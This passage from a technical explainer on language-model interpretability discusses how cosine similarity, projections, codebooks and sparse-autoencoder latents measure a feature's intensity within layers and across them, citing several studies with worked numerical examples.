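| Activation | Amount along (1, 0) | Length | Cosine |
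|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| (3, 40) | 3 | 40.1 | 0.07 |
| (0.3, 4) | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.07 |

The second activation, (3, 40), contains as much of the feature as the first, while the third, (0.3, 4), contains a tenth as much. The second and third have the same cosine with the feature because (3, 40) is ten times (0.3, 4). Only the projection or the length shows whether the cosine is low because the activation contains a lot of other content or because the feature is weak.

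Other active features can greatly lower a feature's cosine similarity with an activation, even when none of them dominates. If an activation is the sum of n equally strong, orthogonal features, each has a cosine of 1/√n with it, which is 1 for a single feature, 0.5 for 4 and 0.25 for 16. With 300 features, each cosine would be about 0.06, which may be hard to distinguish from chance, depending on the number of dimensions. Real features are neither equally strong nor orthogonal, and the strongest should have cosines well above this, but there is no reason to expect a cosine near 1 even for a clearly present feature.

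If features are a full set of directions at right angles, the squares of an activation's cosines with them always add up to 1. For the activation (3, 4), the squares are 0.36 and 0.64. One feature's squared cosine can therefore grow only if another's shrinks, even if the activation now contains more of every feature.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) gives a related way to read a single cosine. It first uses independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent axes, to express embeddings (vectors that represent words or texts) in more interpretable coordinates. It then scales two vectors to length 1 and multiplies them axis by axis, and the products add up to the cosine. For example, the activation (3, 4) scales to (0.6, 0.8), and its cosine with the code (0.8, 0.6) is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8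 × 0.6 = 0.96. Each axis contributes half, so an interpretation of the code based on the first axis alone accounts for only half of the high score.

The network's own normalization also dilutes features, so dilution is not purely a flaw in the measurement. With gains of 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13) and (3, 40) into (0.11, 1.41), so the next block receives the feature in the first coordinate at about an eighth of the strength in the second case. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* notes that the model normalizes the whole combination of features, while its own analysis approximates this by normalizing each feature's contribution separately. Separate normalization hides dilution completely, because 3d and 0.3d normalize to the same vector.

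But the full amount of the feature is still in the residual stream. If a later block adds (0, −36) to (3, 40), the result is (3, 4), and the cosine returns to 0.6 while the feature's component stays at 3. The cosine is therefore a better measure than the projection of what the next block receives, but a worse one of how much of the feature the stream holds.

A single cosine cutoff for all tokens is also risky because cosine similarity can depend on how common a word is. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied word representations from BERT, an older language model. They found that, compared with human judgements, cosine similarity underestimated how similar frequent words were to other uses of the same word and to other words. The effect remained after they controlled for words with several meanings. They suspect that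 the representations of frequent and rare words have different geometry. They compared pairs of words rather than activations and feature directions, so the finding may not carry over, but it would be worth checking a cutoff on common and rare words separately.

### A shared offset

Activations from the same place in a network may share a large component, which can keep their cosine similarity high even when their other components differ. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, although their second entries are opposite. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1.

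The offset also distorts feature intensities. Before it is subtracted, both activations have a cosine of 0.995 with (1, 0), so that feature looks strong even though it doesn't distinguish them. Their cosines with (0, 1), the direction that does distinguish them, are only 0.1 and −0.1. Subtracting the offset changes these cosines to 1 and −1.

For a dot product, an offset adds the same constant to every score and leaves the ranking intact. It can reverse a ranking by cosine. Measure two activations against (1, 0), with a shared offset of (0, 10):

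| Activation | Cosine | After subtracting (0, 10) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 0.10 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 12) | 0.16 | (2, 2) | 0.71 |

The usual remedy is to subtract the average activation before computing the cosine, which is called centring. Sparse autoencoders often do something similar. Naihin and Stambler subtract the decoder's offset from the activation before scoring it, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* starts that offset at the mean or the geometric median of the activations (the point with the smallest total distance to them). Training can then move the offset away from its starting value.

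Another approach uses differences between activations. Walker takes pairs of activations, one from each side of the boundary between two concepts, subtracts one from the other, scales the differences to length 1 and fits a vector as similar to them as possible. The subtraction cancels anything the two activations share. For the pair above, (10, 1) − (10, −1) = (0, 2), which points along the second axis.

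Centring subtracts the average activation, so the result depends on which texts are averaged. If they are all in Korean, centring removes most of what the feature "this text is in Korean" contributes to their activations, and the feature will seem weak or absent. Averaging over a broad sample, chosen before the test, avoids this. Centring also makes the cosine unreliable for activations close to the average. If the average is (10, 0), the activation (10.01, 0) becomes (0.01, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with (1, 0) even though the deviation could easily be noise.

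The layer norm in the codebook transformer does not necessarily remove an offset shared by many vectors. It subtracts the mean of a vector's own entries from each entry, while centring subtracts the mean of many vectors, taken entry by entry. For example, the cosine of (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) is again 0.98, and centring them on their mean changes it to −1. Layer norm subtracts 3.67 from every entry of the first vector and 3 from every entry of the second, which gives a cosine of 0.985. It then divides each vector by its standard deviation, which does not affect the cosine.

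### Cosines depend on the coordinates

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) identifies a more general problem with learned vectors by analysing linear models simple enough to solve exactly. The cosine similarities between embeddings were not unique for some of these models, and for others the regularization used in training, which penalizes large weights, implicitly controlled the similarities.

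Suppose a film recommender predicts a rating from the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector. Two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first entry of every film vector and divide the first entry of every user vector by three, every prediction stays the same, but the two films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8.

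The same is true of an ordinary attention head. One matrix produces the head's output and another maps it into the residual stream, so the first matrix can triple the output's first entry and the second can undo the change without affecting the model's behaviour. If the head's output is (3, 4) and the feature direction is (1, 0), this rescaling changes them to (9, 4) and (3, 0), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.91. A dot-product readout can stay at 3 if its row changes from (1, 0) to (⅓, 0).

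A cosine measured there partly depends on which of many equivalent networks training produced. The head outputs of the retrained codebook model can't be rescaled freely, because rescaling them could change which codes the model selects. Rescaling is also more restricted in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, because stretching one entry changes the length that RMSNorm divides by. The residual stream can still be rotated, but rotations don't affect cosines.

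### When the highest cosine means the nearest code

Selecting the code with the highest cosine and selecting the nearest code sometimes come to the same thing. The squared distance between an activation a and a code c is

$$\|a - c\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|c\|^2 - 2\,\|a\|\,\|c\| \cos(a, c)$$

For a given activation, the first term is the same for every code. If all codes have the same length, the second term and the factor in front of the cosine are also the same for every code. The distance then falls as the cosine rises, so both rules give the same ranking and the same top k. The dot product, ‖a‖‖c‖cos(a, c), also gives this ranking.

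With codes of different lengths, the three rules can pick three different winners. For the activation (1, 0):

| Code | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 0.71 | 5 |

Compared with the target (1, 0), the vector (3, 0) has the highest cosine similarity because it points in exactly the same direction, though it is three times as long. The vector (0.8, 0.6) is closest to the target by distance, and (4, 4) has the largest dot product with it.

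Which code is nearest also depends on the activation's length. If the activation grows to (10, 0), the nearest code is (3, 0), and at (100, 0) it is (4, 4). The activation's direction hasn't changed, so if direction identifies a feature, this favours cosine. Layer norm removes most of this dependence by giving nearly every input the same length, but it doesn't change the lengths of the codes. Tamkin and colleagues don't fix those lengths, so the codes they select are not necessarily the nearest ones.

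### The selection score and the transmitted vector

Because a codebook adds its selected codes at full length, very different cosines can lead to the same output. Suppose a codebook selects one code from (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Activation | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.3) | 0.995 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |
| (3, 2.9) | 0.72 | 0.70 | (1, 0) |
| (2.9, 3) | 0.70 | 0.72 | (0, 1) |

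The cosine with (1, 0) falls from 0.995 in the first row to 0.72 in the second, but the output stays the same. In the third row the cosine is only about 0.02 lower, and the output is a different code. Later layers receive the code at its fixed length, which doesn't indicate how well it matched, though they may get related information from parts of the network that have no codebook. *CodeUnlearn* uses the same rule.

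The cosine in such a model is therefore an observer's measure of how well an activation fits a code. The gap in cosine between the last selected code and the first rejected one still gives some idea of how easily the selection could change, and in the second row that gap is tiny. A researcher may report that a code was "stronger" on one token than another because its cosine was higher, but that difference had no effect through that codebook.

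A coefficient in a sparse autoencoder affects the reconstruction, but the network normally keeps using the original activation. The coefficient affects the network only if researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction or otherwise use the coefficient to change the activation.

An observer's score doesn't feed back into the network, so it can differ from the score used in training. Naihin and Stambler kept the weights of trained dictionaries fixed and read them with the score not used in training. Accuracy at predicting labelled concepts depended on the score used for reading, while reconstruction quality depended on the score used in training. Reading an ordinary sparse autoencoder's latents with cosines might therefore improve concept detection without retraining, though the cosines would not be the coefficients the decoder was trained to use.

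### Using the cosine as a graded strength

Some researchers have used cosines with a codebook as graded values, though not in language models. The image classifiers of Janusz and colleagues score codes by cosine, but a softmax then makes each score depend on the other codes. A more direct precedent is *Codebook based Audio Feature Representation for Music Information Retrieval* (Vaizman, McFee and Lanckriet, 2013), which cut songs into frames of about a tenth of a second and described each frame by its cosine similarity to every vector in a codebook. All codes had length 1, so the code with the highest cosine was also the nearest one, and the paper treated the cosines as a softer version of vector quantization.

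They prefer the cosine to the plain dot product because it stays between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to interpret and process, and because it stops frames with large magnitudes from dominating the summary of a song. In preliminary tests, dividing by the frame's magnitude clearly improved performance. Before computing any cosine, they also standardized the audio features to have a mean of zero, which removes the shared offset.

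Small cosines turned out to be partly noise. Vaizman and colleagues set cosines below a threshold to zero and subtracted the threshold from the rest, so with a threshold of 0.4, a cosine of 0.6 became 0.2. When they averaged the resulting values over a song, a moderate threshold worked better than none, but a very high one discarded too much.

They tested the descriptions by ranking songs for tags such as genres and counting how many of the top ten had the tag. With 1,024 codes, the best version of each method scored as follows:

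| Description of each frame | Share of the top ten with the tag |
|---|---|
| Sparse coefficients | 24.6% |
| Eight nearest codes, on or off | 23.5% |
| Cosine with every code | 21.2% |
| No codebook | 10% |
| Chance | 2% |

The cosines preserved much of the useful information but scored lower than both sparse coefficients and a list of the nearest codes. This is an old result on audio, and the scores are for whole songs rather than single frames, so it doesn't establish how well a cosine measures a feature in a language model. It does suggest that a graded score isn't necessarily more informative than a record of which codes are nearest.

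## Measuring intensity layer by layer

A feature often has codes or latents in several layers, so researchers can measure its intensity in each one and get a profile, such as 0.1 in layer 3, 0.2 in layer 8 and 0.4 in layer 15. These are separate measurements, not one quantity rising through the network, because each layer has its own activation space and usually its own dictionary. In the codebook transformer, even two heads in the same layer produce vectors in different spaces, and code 512 in one codebook is unrelated to code 512 in another.

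### One number per layer

For a code set F, a simple definition of intensity at layer l is the highest cosine similarity among the set's codes in that layer:

$$I_l(t) = \max_{c \in F_l} \cos(a_c(t), c)$$

Here $a_c(t)$ is the activation vector that c's codebook receives at token t. If a layer has 16 heads, it has 16 such vectors, and each code has to be compared with the vector from its own head. Two alternatives are the mean cosine and the share of the set that the network selects:

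$$\frac{1}{|F_l|} \sum_{c \in F_l} \cos(a_c(t), c), \qquad \frac{n_l(t)}{|F_l|}$$

These definitions are possible but not established. Tamkin and colleagues used cosines only to select codes, and Vaizman and colleagues kept a separate score for each code.

Suppose the set has three codes in a layer, with cosines of 0.42, 0.10 and 0.05. The maximum is 0.42 and the mean is 0.19. If the network selects only the best match, the share of the set's codes selected is one third. On another token the cosines might be 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. The mean is still 0.19, but the maximum is only 0.20, and the network may select none of them.

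As with the rule for counting active codes, the choice depends on why the feature uses several codes. The maximum suits codes that cover different contexts, where the mean would be low just because there are several codes. If the codes carry the meaning in combination, the lowest cosine in the set is better. The share reflects what the codebook passes on, but it is coarse and can't reach 1 if the set has more than k codes in one codebook. If $F_l$ is empty, the intensity at that layer is undefined, and recording it as 0 would add a false dip to the profile.

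### What chance produces

Two random vectors are rarely at exactly right angles. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, give the distribution of their cosines in d dimensions as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the standard deviation is 1/√d. The 410M codebook model has attention heads with 64 dimensions and MLP outputs with 1,024, which gives very different chance levels:

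| | 64 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for one random code | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Average for the best of 10,000 random codes | 0.46 | 0.12 |

A cosine of 0.42 between an activation and its best match in a head's codebook means little, because the best match in a random codebook would usually be slightly higher. In the wider layer, 0.42 is more than three times the cosine that the best random code would reach.

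The bar is lower for a code that the researcher fixed in advance. A single random code in 64 dimensions reaches 0.42 only about once in 4,000 tries. (A researcher who then looks through thousands of tokens should still expect to see it occasionally.)

Chance also raises the maximum cosine as a code set grows, but it doesn't raise the mean. In a 64-dimensional head, one random code has an average cosine of 0 with an activation, but the highest of 20 averages about 0.23. If a set has one code in layer 3 and 20 in layer 10, its maximum will therefore tend to be higher in layer 10, even if the codes represent nothing.

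### Ordinary tokens as a baseline

Random vectors are too easy a baseline. Real activations share an offset and vary much more along some directions than others, and training moves the codes towards these activations. A code may therefore have a fairly high cosine with nearly every token's activation.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counts latents in neighbouring layers as a close match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.3. It describes this threshold as three times the mean similarity of random pairs, so that mean is about 0.1. For random vectors with GPT-2's 768 dimensions, even the average absolute cosine would be only about 0.03, so the random pairs were presumably pairs of real latents.

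A better baseline is the same measure, with the same codes at the same layer, on many unrelated tokens. If these tokens have an average intensity of $\mu_l$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_l$, the standardized intensity is

$$z_l(t) = \frac{I_l(t) - \mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

Suppose a token scores 0.42 in a head in layer 5 and 0.20 in the MLP block in layer 6, so the raw profile falls. Suppose also that unrelated tokens average 0.35 in the head, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and 0.05 in the MLP block, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The token's standardized scores are then 1 and 5, so the standardized profile rises. Standardizing also corrects for the number of codes in the set, since the unrelated tokens were compared with the same number of codes. When the baseline scores are very skewed, a percentile is safer than a standardized score.

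A standardized score shows how unusual the token is at that layer, so a rise from 1 to 5 doesn't mean the network holds five times as much of the feature.

### Do the layers share directions?

Standardizing makes separate measurements easier to compare, but connecting them requires something that stays the same from layer to layer. The residual stream is the natural candidate because each block adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

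Lawson and colleagues measured how much the residual stream changes between layers in six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For 10 million tokens, they subtracted each layer's mean activation and computed the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in adjacent layers. They subtracted the mean because activation vectors get longer with depth, but the main effect is to remove the offset that the tokens' vectors share. The average similarity was higher in larger models.

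Even so, a dictionary trained on one layer fits the others badly. Lawson and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each layer of Pythia-70m and tested it on the others. The table gives the fraction of variance that the reconstruction failed to explain:

| Trained on | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.067 | 0.380 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.676 |
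| Layer 2 | 0.653 | 0.427 | 0.102 | 0.439 | 0.609 |
| Layer 4 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.570 | 0.404 | 0.136 |
| All layers | 0.069 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

One layer away, the unexplained share is already about 0.4. A researcher who takes a decoder column from layer 2 and measures its cosine in every layer may see a peak at layer 2 only because the column comes from that layer.

In the model of Tamkin and colleagues, attention-head codes pass through a matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream, so one should multiply each code by that matrix before comparing it across heads and layers. Codes from MLP blocks go into the stream unchanged, so they don't need this step.

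### Matching latents between layers

If each layer has its own autoencoder, one can look for latents in different layers that represent the same feature. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) matches such latents by the cosine similarity between their decoder columns, which requires only the autoencoders' weights and no text. The matches show where a feature first appears and how its direction changes across layers, and the paper also uses them to steer a model through several layers at once.

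SAE Match, the method in *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), pairs latents one-to-one across layers so that the total squared distance between their weights is as small as possible. For columns of length 1, minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing cosine similarity. But activations in Gemma 2 get longer with depth, and the thresholds of its JumpReLU latents grow with them. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each decoder column by its latent's threshold and divide the encoder row and bias by it, which doesn't change the reconstruction. If a column (0.6, 0.8) has a threshold of 2 in one layer and 3 in the next, the rescaled columns are (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4). Their cosine similarity is still 1, but the distance between them is now 1 instead of 0. This rescaling improved the matches. The growth in length is also a reason not to compare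 raw coefficients across layers, since they can rise just because the activations get longer.

To check the matches, Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of paired latents. In the first layers of Gemma 2 2B, almost none of the pairs had the same meaning, and the number that did began to rise only after layer 10. For latents starting in layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

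The paper mostly attributes the early failures to the autoencoders, which averaged 141 active latents in layer 2, 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4. When the autoencoders had more similar averages, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. So some of the apparent change in the network's features comes from differences between the autoencoders.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* also found that most latents in layer 0 had no close match in layer 1. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of layer 0 latents lacked a match in the next layer, compared with only 16.0% of layer 1 latents. In Gemma-2-2B, the share was 82.8% for layer 0, 51.9% for layer 1 and under 5% in later layers. One plausible reason is that layer 0 mainly represents which token is present, before attention brings in much information from other positions.

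A cosine similarity of 0.3 looks too low to establish that two latents represent the same feature. In Gemma, most latents count as persisting by that threshold well before layer 10, but few of the pairs from SAE Match had the same description at those layers. The two studies matched latents differently and may have used different autoencoders, which could explain some of the discrepancy.

Persistence is not a sign of meaning either. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models trained on gene activity in single cells and found that only 2 to 3% of latents matched one in the adjacent layer. Of the layer-0 latents, 98.2% lasted at most three layers, and 59.6% of these had a biological annotation, compared with only 3.7% of those that lasted longer. GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern, with latents for single tokens persisting more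 than polysemantic ones.

A low match rate also needs a baseline. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same layer can share fewer than half of their latents, so a latent without a match in the next layer does not necessarily represent a feature that disappeared. Training two autoencoders on one layer and matching their latents by the same rule would show how much of the mismatch is due to training alone.

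### When cosine matching misses a causal link

Two latents can have similar decoder columns without one affecting the other. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tests how often cosine matching finds real effects between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M.

They looked for groups of three latents: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of layer 8's MLP block, and a target in the residual stream after layer 8. On tokens where the first two were active, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured how much the target's coefficient changed. They divided this change by the target's standard deviation to put all latents on the same scale, and called an effect strong if the result was at least 2.

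Of 262,735 candidate groups, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither of the first two latents had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. Cosine matching would still have missed 62.1% with a threshold of 0.4. This can happen when several contributions combine. For example, if a target points along the sum of three orthogonal vectors of equal length, its cosine with each is only 0.58.

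When the MLP latent and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the effect was strong in 70.2% of cases, compared with 14.5% overall. So cosine matching finds many real links, but a low cosine is poor evidence that there is no link.

The 88% figure may not hold generally. It counts groups of three, so the same link between an MLP latent and a target is counted once for each stream latent grouped with it. In Gemma-3-4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, and the corresponding figure was 53.6%.

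### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoid matching latents between layers by training a single autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers. Each layer's activation is a separate training example. Because every layer shares the same latents, a latent's coefficients across layers form its profile. The main version is a TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents per activation and 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. It fits each layer about as well as an autoencoder trained on that layer alone, as the last row of the table above shows.

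Lawson and colleagues found that, for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that this layer varied between tokens. They had expected a latent to stay active at later layers once it became active. To measure how much the layer varied, they treated it as a random variable, weighted by the latent's coefficients, and computed the variance. For example, if a latent is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 5 on the other half, the variance across tokens is 1, but the variance for each token is 0. In the actual models, the variance for a single token was about 1 to 10% of the variance across tokens.

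One possible explanation is that the autoencoder learned a separate copy of the same latent for each layer. Lawson and colleagues looked for such copies among the decoder columns and found few pairs with high cosine similarity. They also translated each layer's activations into coordinates closer to the last layer's before encoding them. Latents then stayed active over slightly more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was similar.

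A feature may be present at more layers than these results suggest. A latent can drop to 0 because 32 others are now larger, even if its own direction is nearly as strong as before. The cosine between each layer's activation and the latent's decoder column, computed after subtracting that layer's mean, would decline gradually in such a case instead of dropping abruptly like the coefficient. It would also compare layers more fairly than separate dictionaries do, because it uses the same direction at every layer. But if the network rotates the feature's direction from layer to layer, the cosine will fall even though the feature is still present.

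### One codebook between two layers

The cross-layer codebook of Garg and colleagues, called CLVQ-VAE, predicts an upper layer's activations from codes for a lower layer. Before choosing a code, it changes the lower-layer activation x slightly:

$$z = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx + b)$$

LN is layer norm, and W, b and α are learned, with α capped at 0.5 so that z stays fairly close to the original. The method assigns z to the nearest of 400 codes by Euclidean distance. During training, it instead samples from the five nearest codes, with closer ones more likely, which keeps more of the codebook in use. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, Garg and colleagues applied the method to layers 28 and 32 of Llama-2-7B and layers 32 and 36 of Qwen2.5-3B.

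The codes depend on context as well as on the word. For example, "entertainment" mapped to code 137 in a negative film review and code 73 in a positive one. In the tests that removed a code's direction, CLVQ-VAE reduced the classifier's accuracy more than any other method in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Clustering reduced it the most in 3, a single-layer codebook in 2, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in 1 each.

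Fourteen annotators also guessed the model's predictions for 19 film reviews from word clouds alone. They were right 78.2% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's codes and 54.1% with clusters. This study didn't include a single-layer codebook, so it doesn't show that spanning two layers caused the improvement. Language-model judges did compare the two versions, and gave average ratings of 1.89 to CLVQ-VAE and 1.82 to the single-layer one, a small gap given the standard deviation of almost 0.9.

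CLVQ-VAE doesn't produce a layer profile. It chooses the code from the lower layer alone, so the cosine between z and the code measures intensity in that layer, not the upper one. Each pair of layers also needs its own trained model, with its own codes. The method is better suited to finding which lower-layer information helps predict a later layer than to tracking a feature's strength across layers.

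### Why a profile rises

A cosine can rise because the feature got stronger, because the rest of the activation got weaker, or because the later layer's dictionary has a better code for the feature. As with dilution, measuring the projection and the activation's length is enough to tell the first two causes apart. It isn't enough to rule out a better code, which also raises the projection.

One way to separate all three is to construct a reference direction at each layer without using the dictionary. Take labelled examples with and without the feature, subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other, and scale the result to length 1. Then measure new examples against both the code and the reference direction. Suppose the layer-5 code has a cosine of 0.5 with the reference direction, and the cosine between the code and an activation doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 in layer 6:

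| | Projection onto the reference | Length of the activation | Cosine with the reference | Cosine with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Layer 6, stronger feature | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Layer 6, less of everything else | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Layer 6, better code | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three layer-6 rows have the same cosine with the code, but they differ in their projection onto the reference and in the activation's length. A general loss of other content is the least likely explanation in the residual stream, because activations usually get longer with depth. It is more plausible for attention heads, which compute a new output in every layer.

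How well dictionaries fit can vary enough between layers to matter. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trained autoencoders of the same size on every layer of a model for clinical data. On one dataset, they explained essentially all of the variance at the input, 84.8% at layer 6 and 86.0% at layer 9. The paper calls this a U-shaped curve, although on a second dataset the figure kept falling, from 89.5% at layer 6 to 88.4% at layer 9. Explained variance is only a rough warning sign, since a dictionary can fit a layer well overall but lack a good code for a particular feature.

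A falling profile can have the opposite causes, or the later layer may represent the feature with codes that the researcher left out of $F_l$. If the reference direction still separates the labelled examples in that layer, the feature is still present, and the researcher should look for the missing codes.

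## On-or-off codes compared with graded strengths

Researchers who measure a feature's intensity assume that the size of the number is meaningful. Tamkin and colleagues built their codebooks partly because they doubt this. They call the two working definitions of a feature "features-as-directions" and "features-as-points", and argue that on-or-off codes avoid several problems with graded directions.

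### Several features on one direction

A network can use different values along one direction for different features. The simplest way is to use positive values for one feature and negative values for another that never occurs at the same time. The next layer can separate the two by multiplying the value by 1 and by −1 and applying a ReLU to each result. For example, a value of −3 gives 0 for the first feature and 3 for the second.

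In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero, which left few enough connections to trace by hand. In one model, they found a single number that is positive on an opening double quote and negative on an opening single quote. A later attention head copies this number to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the matching quote.

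Tamkin and colleagues also show how a network could read three features from one value x, using

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x,\; 2x - 1,\; 5x - 7)$$

The softmax gives the highest score the largest share. The scores x and 2x − 1 are equal at x = 1, and 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 are equal at x = 2. So the leading score changes at those two points:

| x | Scores | Shares for "low", "medium" and "high" |
|---|---|---|
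| 0 | 0, −1, −7 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 |
| 1 | 1, 1, −2 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 3 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 8 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 |

"Medium" leads only narrowly at x = 1.5, but the network could widen the lead by multiplying all three scores by 10. This would raise the share for "medium" to 0.99 and keep the switch points at 1 and 2.

If x were a latent's coefficient, a researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would find the "high" feature and mistake "medium" for a weaker form of it. The example shows that a network could encode features this way, but not how often networks do.

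### What a middling value means

A graded value can be ambiguous even when its direction carries only one feature. Tamkin and colleagues ask whether the value reflects the network's confidence or the feature's strength. They also ask whether a feature is present if its value is 0.52 and that is higher than its value on 90% of inputs. The answer depends on what later weights do with the value.

Some researchers therefore discard the strengths. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) calls the size of a latent's activation poorly understood and leaves it out of its default method. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) combines each latent's activations over a text and converts the result to on or off before classifying the text, partly to remove weak activations.

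Gao and colleagues found a graded value they could interpret. One of their models has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough.

Suppose the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model wrongly closes it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the mechanism and then confirmed it. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

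A low value can mean either a shallow list or a long one, and the network itself fails to distinguish the two. But reducing the value to "some brackets" or "no brackets" would entirely lose the difference between flat and nested lists. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features can't be reduced to on or off, and that fully explaining those features means accounting for their strength too.

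### Information in small coefficients

Tamkin and colleagues also worry that a network could "smuggle" information through weak activations. An L1 penalty makes coefficients small without forcing them to be exactly zero. Suppose one latent has a coefficient of 10, 100 others have coefficients of 0.5, and all their decoder columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Together, the weak latents add a vector of length √100 × 0.5 = 5, half as long as the strong latent's contribution. A researcher who ignored every coefficient below 1 would miss that vector.

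A TopK autoencoder limits how many latents can be active, but each active latent can still carry information in its exact strength. With 100,000 latents and K = 32, the choice of latents carries at most 414 bits. The 32 coefficients could carry up to 512 more bits if each has 16 bits, whereas a codebook of the same size transmits only the choice of codes.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose give an example of a latent whose meaning changes with its strength. In the top seven tenths of its activation range, it responds to documentation inside Python code. Below that, it responds to a much wider range of text, including text unrelated to code.

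Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how common such changes are, using autoencoders for SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model. They gave another language model five passages that activated the same latent. Four came from one tenth of the latent's activation range and one from a different tenth, and the model had to pick the odd one out. If a latent has one meaning and is either on or off, the strength shouldn't matter, so the model should be right about 20% of the time. With four passages from the top tenth and one from the bottom, it was right 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both on-or-off and limited to one meaning.

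There was no clear evidence of properties that come in degrees either. If weak activations were milder versions of strong ones, finding one strong example among four weak ones should be about as easy as the reverse. But the model was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, possibly because the weak examples vary so much that the strong one looks the most typical. The weak activations weren't pure noise, though. In an easier version of the test, where the odd passage didn't activate the latent at all, accuracy was above chance even for the weakest activations.

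### Replies to the case for codes

The most obvious objection to on-or-off codes is that some properties, such as how positive a review is, come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern, but they suggest that a network could represent degrees by activating several codes for a stronger property, using codes on nearby tokens, or having separate codes for different levels.

With cosine selection, codes for different levels of a feature have to point in different directions. The codes (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the same cosine similarity with every activation, so a codebook can't use one for "mild" and the other for "extreme". It could use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), since a stronger feature usually turns the activation towards its direction. If the activation gets longer without changing direction, the same code is selected and the codebook doesn't record the change.

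Codes can also mix features, as the finite-state-machine experiment showed. Tamkin and colleagues suggest larger codebooks or a variable number of active codes, but they aren't sure that either would solve the problem. Garg and colleagues' cross-layer codebook gives a rough idea of how specific codes are to a known label. Its code for "entertainment" in negative film reviews had a label purity of 91%, but average purity ranged from 60% to 76% across their models and datasets. Some of the less pure codes may still represent a single feature unrelated to the label, such as the names of months.

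The codebooks' best results against graded units come from comparisons with neurons. State codes identified the states of the finite state machine with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same recall. In the language models, codes for simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, had over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. But Tamkin and colleagues had selected codes that looked interpretable, and neurons are a weak baseline because so many are polysemantic. A fairer test would compare on-or-off units with graded ones in the same kind of dictionary.

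### Forcing latents to be on or off

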